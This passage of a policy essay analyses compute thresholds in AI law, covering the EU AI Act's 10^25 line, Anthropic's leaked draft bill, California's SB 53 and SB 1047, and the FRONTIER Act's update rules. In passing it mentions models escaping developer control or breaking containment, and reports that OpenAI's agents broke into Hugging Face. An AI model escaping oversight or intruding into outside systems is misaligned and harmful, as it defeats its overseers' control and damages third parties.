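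Official caution could explain the delay, but so could a wish to keep the law predictable. Bertuzzi describes a tension between predictability and adapting to the market, and companies had just spent a year preparing to comply with 10^25. The Commission may also have lacked the evidence to choose a new number. Its researchers' projections of how many models would pass 10^25 by August 2026 varied too widely to be useful for planning, and any projection for 10^26 would have similar problems.

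The European case shows that outdated thresholds can survive even when people ask for a change. Two large governments, several prominent experts and the Commission's own researchers asked for this one, which did not require a new law. The case is also weak evidence against the prediction that organised companies get thresholds raised, since they and their governments had not succeeded more than a year after the dispute became public. Meanwhile, enforcement gives more companies a reason to build systems around 10^25, and if the argument about sunk costs is right, some of them will become less interested in replacing that threshold.

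### Anthropic's draft bill and the 10^25 line

The dispute in the United States started on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Critics objected to different thresholds in the draft. Opponents of broad regulation thought it would cover too many companies, and safety advocates thought it made a dangerous model too hard to stop.

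David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, was the first to object. He wrote the next day that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was objecting to a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the number in the state laws. On 30 November he argued that the threshold would burden smaller developers, while richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports this argument and puts today's leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

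A hundredfold gap amounts to about three years of growth if the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. A rule based only on compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would therefore reach companies about three years behind the leaders. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of that size takes about 9 million processor-hours on Nvidia's A100, or $18 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Real runs cost more because processors never work at full speed, but a well-funded start-up can afford one, and the price is likely to fall.

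Whether the bill would cover start-ups depends on what else it requires. It is based on the *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy paper that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covers a developer only if its models need more than 10^25 operations *and* it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework but does not state that the bill repeats them.

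The difference is large, as four invented companies show:

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly finances | 10^25 alone | Anthropic's framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million revenue, $200 million research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large software company | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion AI revenue | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
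| Heavily funded new laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million revenue, $1.5 billion research | Covered | Covered | Basic duties only |
| Leading developer | 10^27 | $20 billion AI revenue | Covered | Covered | All duties |

Sacks's warning is right about a rule that uses 10^25 alone. But if the bill keeps the framework's financial tests, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration, even with "eventually", because few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. Compared with the state laws, the framework's lower compute threshold would mainly extend coverage to rich companies that train moderately sized models.

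The exemption for small companies is also evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, mentioned a revenue cut-off on the order of $100 million and invited start-ups to comment on where it should be. The framework's figure is five times higher, which exempts more competitors. Anthropic still has an interest in the result, and Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

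Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics within days. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him at length. Cimino sorted the criticism into four points: the override of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that would justify blocking, and whether Anthropic had responded to the summer's incidents. He did not include Sacks's complaint about the compute threshold.

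### The harm threshold and who may change it

Safety advocates focused on the second threshold. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court in Washington.

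Cimino said that Anthropic took the harm threshold directly from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a large developer must assess and describe, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model. A high figure in a disclosure rule spares companies some paperwork, but in a blocking rule it limits what officials can do in an emergency, so California's reasons for choosing its figures do not carry over to the draft.

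Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, argued that the July attack on Hugging Face showed how such thresholds perform. He wrote that the incident would trigger nothing without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although any reasonable person would want it reported. He was partly wrong about reporting, because Cimino described a separate duty in the draft to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The objection applies more strongly to the blocking power, but that power depends on imminent risk, not harm already done, so a court could in principle act after a harmless incident. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

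Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, told Hashim that a federal law replacing state ones should at least create a system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic had itself recommended in its framework that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

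Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was more sympathetic to the draft and offered a reason for its rigidity. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes his view that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit rulemaking and emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. A hostile president could use flexible powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had recently experienced this kind of vulnerability. In June, government export restrictions forced it to halt access to two of its models for more than two weeks, according to The News International.

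A company in that position gains from a threshold that officials cannot change, even an outdated one, because the company knows what the number is. Hashim and Mowshowitz both believe Anthropic was protecting itself in this way. Their interpretation is plausible but is still an inference, since Cimino gave a different account, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a meaningful standard in court.

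Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision overriding state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi interprets these principles as a minimum and reports that Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before they develop more advanced models. Anthropic had moved towards its critics' position in about six weeks, under public pressure and before any legislator had introduced its bill.

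### Why safety advocates may defend an outdated number

Someone who thinks a threshold is badly chosen may still oppose reopening it, because changing a number in a statute takes an amending bill, and opponents of the law can use that bill to remove other provisions. In New York, Governor Hochul's demand for more specific wording in the RAISE Act ended with a rewritten law that also had lighter duties and penalties.

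Cimino described the same kind of bargain in Congress in his reply, writing that some members have deep reservations about any AI legislation that does not constrain regulation at either the state or federal level. If their votes are needed, getting a better federal threshold may mean giving up state laws. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained that Anthropic's draft was weaker in places than existing state law and would still override it. Bores was defending his own statute, but the draft's supporters and critics agree that it would displace parts of the state laws.

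People who expect better terms later also have a reason to accept a poor threshold now. In October 2026 Mowshowitz wanted to fight any such bill in the session between the November elections and the new Congress, because he expected a stronger negotiating position afterwards. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, which cites Reuters, Democrats plan to pursue independent testing and corporate liability when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

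No documented case shows an advocate defending 10^26 itself on these grounds. The American advocates were defending state laws that happen to contain it. In Europe, where the Commission can change the number without opening the rest of the Act, Bengio and others supported an update. We would expect this difference if advocates fear reopening a law more than changing its number, but two cases are too few to establish the pattern.

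### Companies that stay just below a line

A threshold can change what companies build as well as what they lobby for. Evidence comes from France, where many labour laws began to apply when a firm reached 50 employees. At that size it had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and it faced extra duties if it dismissed ten or more people at once. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an excess of French firms just below 50 employees and a shortage just above, using data from 1995 to 2007.

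They used the size of this distortion to estimate what the laws cost. In their model, the rules had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages could not fully adjust and 0.9 per cent if they could. These losses depend on the model, whereas the clustering was observed directly.

Some of the clustering may also come from how firms report their size. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu (2022) argue in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that French firms near a regulatory threshold under-report their size. Similarly, rules on merged models and synthetic data leave a developer near a compute threshold some choice about what to count. A test based on "AI-derived" revenue, like the one in Anthropic's framework, would let a company with many products decide how much of its income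 to attribute to AI.

An AI developer would have less to gain from shrinking its training run than a French firm had from not hiring a fiftieth worker. Suppose a developer values each tenfold increase in training compute at $200 million and expects compliance to cost $10 million. It would shrink a run to stay below 10^25 only if the lost compute was worth less than $10 million, so it would cut a planned run of up to about 1.12 × 10^25 and go ahead with anything larger. If compliance cost $100 million, it would cut runs of up to about 3.2 × 10^25. These values are invented, but they show that a threshold should distort very few runs if the duties it triggers are light, though it could distort many if they are heavy.

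No public evidence shows that a developer has reduced a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Some Chinese models fell just short of 10^25, but US export controls had limited their makers' access to chips, which is enough to explain the shortfall. The closest documented case is Nvidia, which designed chips to fall just under the export limits.

Researchers would struggle to find such clustering in AI even if it existed. The French study used records for all firms, whereas outsiders know of far fewer large models and have to estimate the compute of many of them. Those estimates are too rough to distinguish a run of 9 × 10^24 operations from one of 1.2 × 10^25. To detect clustering, regulators would need developers' own logs, including logs for models just below the threshold, which developers currently have no duty to report to anyone.

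## Review duties, delegated updates and sunset clauses

Legislators who expect a threshold to go out of date can provide for its correction. They can let an official change it (a *delegated update*), order an official to reconsider it at set times (a *review duty*), or make a provision lapse on a fixed date unless they renew it (a *sunset clause*). Without one of these, only another statute can change the threshold. The AI laws and bills that use these devices differ in who may act, what evidence they must weigh, how long a change takes, and whether the threshold may go down as well as up. In nearly all of them, the existing threshold stays in force if nobody acts.

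### The Commission's power over the European threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a *delegated act*, which alters or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission may raise or lower the number and may add benchmarks and other indicators. It is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art as technology develops, for example through better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The article does not require evidence that models above the new number are more dangerous than those below it.

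The wording could support lowering the threshold because algorithms improve or raising it because the state of the art advances.

Article 97 sets the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment, and then adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object and can extend the period by three more. Either can block the act but not amend it. If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 March 2027, it could take effect in early June, or in early September if either institution extended the period.

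The Commission cannot use this procedure for every correction that might be needed. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that these include provisions that require political choices. Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 looks legally safe, since the legislators expressly provided for such changes. Dropping compute altogether would be riskier, because Article 51(3) provides for amending the thresholds and *supplementing* the benchmarks, and an opponent could argue that choosing a new basis for regulation is a political decision.

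The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the period ends, around the start of November 2028. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. The threshold has no expiry date, so if the power lapsed or was revoked, the threshold would stay where it was until the legislators amended the Act.

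Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" but sets no date for doing so. By contrast, the Commission must assess every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited AI practices and high-risk uses. It has not amended the threshold so far, for reasons that may include caution, a wish for predictability and a lack of evidence.

### What SB 1047 would have given a California agency

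SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a deadline for updates, which the European power lacks. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations every year updating the compute thresholds for original training and for fine-tuning. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The agency could have raised or lowered both thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the bill's separate $100 million cost test.

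The bill also required the agency to aim its definition at models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and to consider how much compute developers had used to train models already identified as likely to cause or enable such harm. This comes close to requiring validation, but it would have been hard to carry out at first, because few or no such models might have been identified by early 2027.

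The 10^26 threshold would have applied until the agency acted, so an agency that found the task too hard could have left the number unchanged, much as the Secretary of Commerce did under President Biden's order.

### California's yearly recommendations

In SB 53, passed in 2025, the legislature kept the yearly review but made it advisory. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the provision. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It reports its recommendations to the legislature and cannot change the definitions itself.

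The Department's instructions also changed. Under SB 1047 the agency would have looked for models that pose a significant risk. The Department must instead make sure that "frontier model" covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and that "large frontier developer" covers companies with ample resources. It can still consider danger, because it must assess evidence relevant to the purposes of the law. But a reviewer who takes the stated target literally would count the models that now exceed 10^26 and would probably recommend a higher threshold as the count grows. Erben and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a similar target in Europe.

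The Department must weigh criteria such as simplicity and outside verification. The existing measure, compute, meets these better than a capability test would, however well the test tracked risk. The Department could still recommend a capability test, because the criteria are matters to consider and not conditions.

The California Department of Technology began by inviting public comments on each definition through an online form. It accepted them until the end of May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before OpenAI rated a model Critical for cyberattacks in September. The Department may consider those events on its own initiative, but the public comments predate them.

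The first report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in the state's tracker of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, listed no filing in August. The page lists a due date every January until 2039.

Even a prompt report would take time to have any effect. California's legislature normally finishes its work for the year in September, and most new statutes take effect the following January. If the Department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agreed at the first opportunity, the change would usually apply from January 2028. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would have quadrupled in size by then. The legislature can act faster through an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote.

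Legislators will have other reasons to reopen SB 53 in 2027. In November 2026 a panel appointed by Newsom recommended letting state officials shut down dangerous AI systems, licensing auditors, and cutting the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* does not list a new compute threshold among the panel's proposals. A bill that carried out some of those proposals could easily include a revised definition, if the Department's report arrived in time and legislators wanted one.

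If the legislature ignores the report, the 10^26 threshold remains. A 2024 federal bill had the same weakness. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would have set a threshold of 10^26, and the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress recommended changes to it at least every two years.

A recommendation can be useful even if it isn't binding. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and legislators would find it hard to miss a public report that called 10^26 outdated. US computer export controls suggest some caution, though. GAO criticised their computer measure in 2000, and officials took more than five years to replace it, even though they could do so without a new statute, unlike California's Department.

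### Duties dated before their standards existed

The European Union's AI Act set a date for developers' duties, but the technical standards for measuring compliance were not ready in time. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it leaves the details to those standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and regulators may disagree.

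In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, but the duties for systems like the recruitment software were still due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and by a final date at the latest. The Parliament and the Council wanted certainty, so they kept only the final dates: 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

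The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were missing, but also because many member states had not appointed the authorities that were to enforce the rules and industry had pressed for relief. The compute thresholds had a different problem, since the EU set a number that went out of date, while for high-risk systems it set a deadline before the standards were finished. In both cases, legislators made a technical judgement binding before the technical work was done.

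The legislators took about eight months to pass the postponement. That is fast for an EU law but slower than a delegated act, which takes three to six months once the Commission has adopted it. They had a public deadline, and without the postponement companies would have been in legal difficulty the following week. An outdated compute threshold creates no such pressure. The new dates also repeat part of the original mistake, because if the standards are late again, the legislators will have to choose between another postponement and duties that nobody knows how to meet.

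### Laws that expire

Some American drafters have tried expiry dates. The most prominent example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Its bar on state laws on AI model development would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use a model after its release. The draft sets the same limit on its independent audit requirement.

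The three-year limit appears to be a concession. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year provision too, predicting that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he was criticising the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year clause is in the June draft.

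Fiefia also argued that states can test different approaches for federal lawmakers to learn from. That is a fair argument for leaving states free to legislate, though they have tested very little on compute thresholds. His own bill, which failed in the Utah Senate earlier in the year, used a threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million, like the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

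Congress would have to decide after three years whether to renew the provisions, but neither expiry clause requires a study of how its provision has worked. The same part of the draft orders the head of GAO to report within a year, but on regulatory obstacles to AI innovation.

If Congress did nothing, the states' laws would probably become enforceable again, because federal preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. The draft would also forbid states to "establish" such laws in the meantime, so California might not be able to update its definition. Companies could then face a state threshold of 10^26 that nobody had revised since 2025. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the largest would be 64 times the size it was at the start of the three years.

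The draft's own 10^26 threshold has no expiry date, and neither do the thresholds in force in the EU and California. The New York and Illinois laws do not appear to have one either.

### Whether legislators use the deadline

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit uncertain subjects because legislators can decide again once they know more. Rebecca Kysar was more sceptical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring provisions in the US tax code. She wrote that expiry dates help lawmakers hide the long-term cost of tax breaks and give interest groups a regular reason to pay for lobbying. She also argued that Congress extends the provisions without seriously examining them.

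The research tax credit fits her account. Congress enacted it in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Its beneficiaries were well organised and knew when it would expire, while few people had a reason to oppose it. A compute threshold that favoured established companies could likewise be extended repeatedly and then made permanent.

Surveillance law offers a better precedent for Gersen's argument. Parts of the USA PATRIOT Act expired on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress restored most of them but ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The deadline gave critics leverage, although most of their evidence came from Edward Snowden's disclosures two years earlier. Some of these provisions lapsed again in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

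Thresholds can also stay in force after the law behind them expires, as happened with the export controls on computers. The Export Administration Act, the main authority for those controls, lapsed in 1994 and, after a brief renewal, again in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring national emergencies, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. During that period, officials repeatedly raised the computer threshold and replaced the measure once, but the statute's lapse had little to do with either change.

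These cases are about taxes, surveillance and trade, so they are a rough guide to AI. They suggest that an expiry date leads to a real reassessment when somebody brings new evidence and has enough votes to block a simple renewal. A sunset clause on a compute threshold would also need a sensible default in case legislators can't agree on a new threshold. If a 10^26 threshold lapsed without a replacement, a law whose scope depended on it would cover nobody, and a company could escape regulation by preventing agreement until the date passed.

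### How the FRONTIER Act would update its triggers

Obernolte and Trahan's second attempt, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines a delegated update with a review duty. They developed it as part of the same framework as the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives text sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tier below it as well as its own:

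| Tier | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

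A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could increase the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, after public notice and comment. The bill's instruction to cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk is better than California's instruction because it refers to risk directly.

The bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold, even though the factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. In response to such advances, the Under Secretary could only decline to raise the number. If an agency found in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help people build biological weapons, it would have to ask Congress for a new law.

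The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons, which is more than the EU requires. A new figure could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation and would apply only to later obligations. If the Under Secretary set the compute figure to match the largest training runs of the day and changed it only at these reviews, two and a half years could pass before the next figure took effect. At fourfold annual growth, the largest runs would by then be 4^2.5, or 32, times as large. The Under Secretary could act sooner but would not have to.

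Other parts of the bill treat outdated measures more strictly. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and could tighten as well as relax them. An organisation applying for a licence to assess the largest developers would have to explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technical change made those methods obsolete. The bill has no equivalent rule for the compute threshold that decides which developers it covers.

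The bill also puts an expiry date on orders under its emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Renewal would therefore require someone to look at the evidence again. The drafters could set a short deadline because a lapsed order affects one model, whereas a lapsed threshold would affect every developer.

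The June draft gave an end date for the bill's preemption of state laws, but the summary does not. The preemption would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Raising the federal threshold could therefore leave a gap in oversight. If it rose from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the federal rules would no longer cover a developer whose largest run took 5 × 10^26, and its state might not be able to regulate it instead.

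Trahan has since moved to close at least part of this gap. On 19 November 2026 she released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that the full text has not appeared, so it is not known whether the revised bill would let the Under Secretary lower a threshold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The House referred the original bill to two committees in July. Unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and any later version will have to be introduced as a new bill.

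The July text contains a faulty cross-reference that should be corrected before then. The clause that allows increases refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions and has no subsection (l). The meaning is clear enough, because the definition is twelfth in the list and "l" is the twelfth letter of the alphabet.

The table compares these instruments. SB 1047 never became law, and the last two rows describe proposals that Congress has not passed.

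| Instrument | Who may change it | Evidence to weigh | Speed | Direction | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | Commission; Parliament or Council can block | Technological developments, state of the art | Three to six months after adoption; no deadline to start | Up or down | 10^25 stays |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Compute of models identified as dangerous, federal thresholds, public input | Every year from 2027 | Up or down | 10^26 stays |
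| SB 53, section 22757.14 | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Technical developments, federal and international definitions, ease of use | Yearly advice; a new statute usually applies the next January | Up or down | 10^26 stays |
| EU Omnibus of 2026 | Parliament and Council | None prescribed | About eight months | Later dates for duties | Duties would have applied without standards |
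| Great American AI Act draft, preemption clause | Congress | None prescribed | Ends after three years | Renew or lapse | State laws probably revive; the federal 10^26 stays |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce | Catastrophic risk, efficiency, costs, inflation | Review every two years, then at least 180 days | Up only | 10^26 stays |

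## Thresholds that move with the frontier or can be rebutted

A badly chosen threshold does less harm if it can be adjusted or overridden without amending the rule. The threshold can rise automatically with the size of the largest training runs, or officials can correct the result for a single model, as the EU's AI Act allows. Other designs use compute only to choose which models to test, or use the developer's spending instead.

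### A threshold tied to the largest training run

A *relative threshold* sets the line at a distance from the current frontier instead of at a fixed number. Erben and colleagues sketch one that would sit ten times below the largest known training run. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations and grows fivefold a year, the threshold moves as follows:

| Year | Largest run | Threshold | New model trained with 2 × 10^26 |
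|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Covered |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Not covered |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | Not covered |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe how a regulator could run a threshold that moves with the frontier. The regulator would record the size of the largest existing model on a given date. Any model trained in the next three months would carry extra reporting duties if it was at least a tenth of that size. A developer would know the threshold before a short training run began, but perhaps not before it bought the hardware.

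Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. The rows for fixed thresholds below come from subtracting each year's median total from the next:

| New models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

An agency with enough staff to examine 15 models a year could keep up under the relative threshold but would soon fall behind under either fixed threshold. But the forecast is uncertain, and its 90 per cent interval for the relative threshold in 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

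The steady count also follows largely from how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. They divide each year's training compute among models according to their size relative to the largest, using proportions from 2017 to 2023, so total compute can grow without changing the number of models near the top. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. For 2024 they used the largest model in their data, GPT-4o, which was smaller than the largest model of 2023, and the median count jumped to 31. When the largest model stops growing, other developers catch up and more models come within range of it.

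### What a relative threshold lets go

Suppose that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in year 0 can help a novice build a biological weapon. The regulator examines it and requires strict safeguards. A year later, another developer uses the same compute to train a model that is no less dangerous. The threshold has since risen to 2.5 × 10^26, so the second model carries no duties. The first model might also lose its safeguards if the rule reclassified existing models every quarter.

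Better training methods make the problem worse. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations in year 1 is equivalent to about 7.2 × 10^26 in year 0, more than the largest run at that time. The threshold would then exempt a model more capable than any the regulator had seen a year earlier. Erben and colleagues consider this failure to account for efficiency the most serious drawback of a relative threshold.

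Kumar and Manning leave open whether risk depends on the absolute amount of compute or on distance from the frontier. The answer probably varies with the type of harm. For cyberattacks, distance may matter, because defenders with a newer model can find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit with an older one. But a better model doesn't make instructions for growing a pathogen less useful, unless someone has used it to improve vaccines or screening. A threshold set relative to the frontier is therefore better suited to giving regulators an early look at new models than to controlling a particular capability.

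### Who reports the largest run

To apply a fixed threshold, a developer needs to know only its own compute, while a relative threshold also depends on a figure from the leading company. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information strategically to move the threshold. If the leader in the example announced a run of 2 × 10^27 operations instead of 5 × 10^26, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and exempt some of the leader's own smaller models. If the leader kept a large run secret, the threshold would stay low and its smaller competitors would remain covered. Regulators could ask for the figures in confidence, but other companies then couldn't check the threshold that applies to them.

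Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using the growth trend across leading models, which no single company controls. A regulator could publish a schedule in which the threshold rises fivefold a year, and developers could plan around it. But the schedule would become inaccurate if growth slowed. If the largest runs grew only threefold a year, they would reach 4.5 × 10^27 operations after two years, while the scheduled threshold would be 1.25 × 10^27. The rule would then cover only models within a factor of 3.6 of the largest, instead of a factor of ten.

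Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Because training runs typically take two to six months, they would have regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds to reduce surprises. Continuous assessment gives up the main advantage of an automatic rule, which is that it works even if officials do nothing.

A relative definition can also use capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The definition accounts for efficiency because it measures results. If the best scores barely improve in a year, however, very few systems qualify, because a model must almost match the current best to be less than a year behind. A slowdown has the opposite effect on a compute-based threshold. The definition also misses a specialised model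 that is dangerous in one field but scores poorly overall. The paper therefore suggests several thresholds, any one of which would be sufficient, with separate ones for particular risks.

The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would be more closely tied to risk than one based on compute, but it would need reliable tests, which researchers have not yet produced for most dangers.

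### Rebutting the European presumption

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a *rebuttable presumption*, so a developer can contest the classification of its own model.

Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces its text. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may include in the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification and the developer must still meet the duties that come with it.

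The Commission's 2025 guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The legal commentary Technology's Legal Edge adds that a developer cannot rebut the classification by showing that it has mitigated the risk. That makes sense, because mitigation is one of the duties the classification imposes, and a developer that escaped the classification by adding safeguards would then be free to remove them.

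The timing makes a rebuttal difficult. A developer usually knows before training starts that it will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify, and submit its arguments, before it has a model to test. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that developers could compare the planned model's design with those of existing models. This is weak evidence, since two models of similar design can differ greatly after reinforcement learning.

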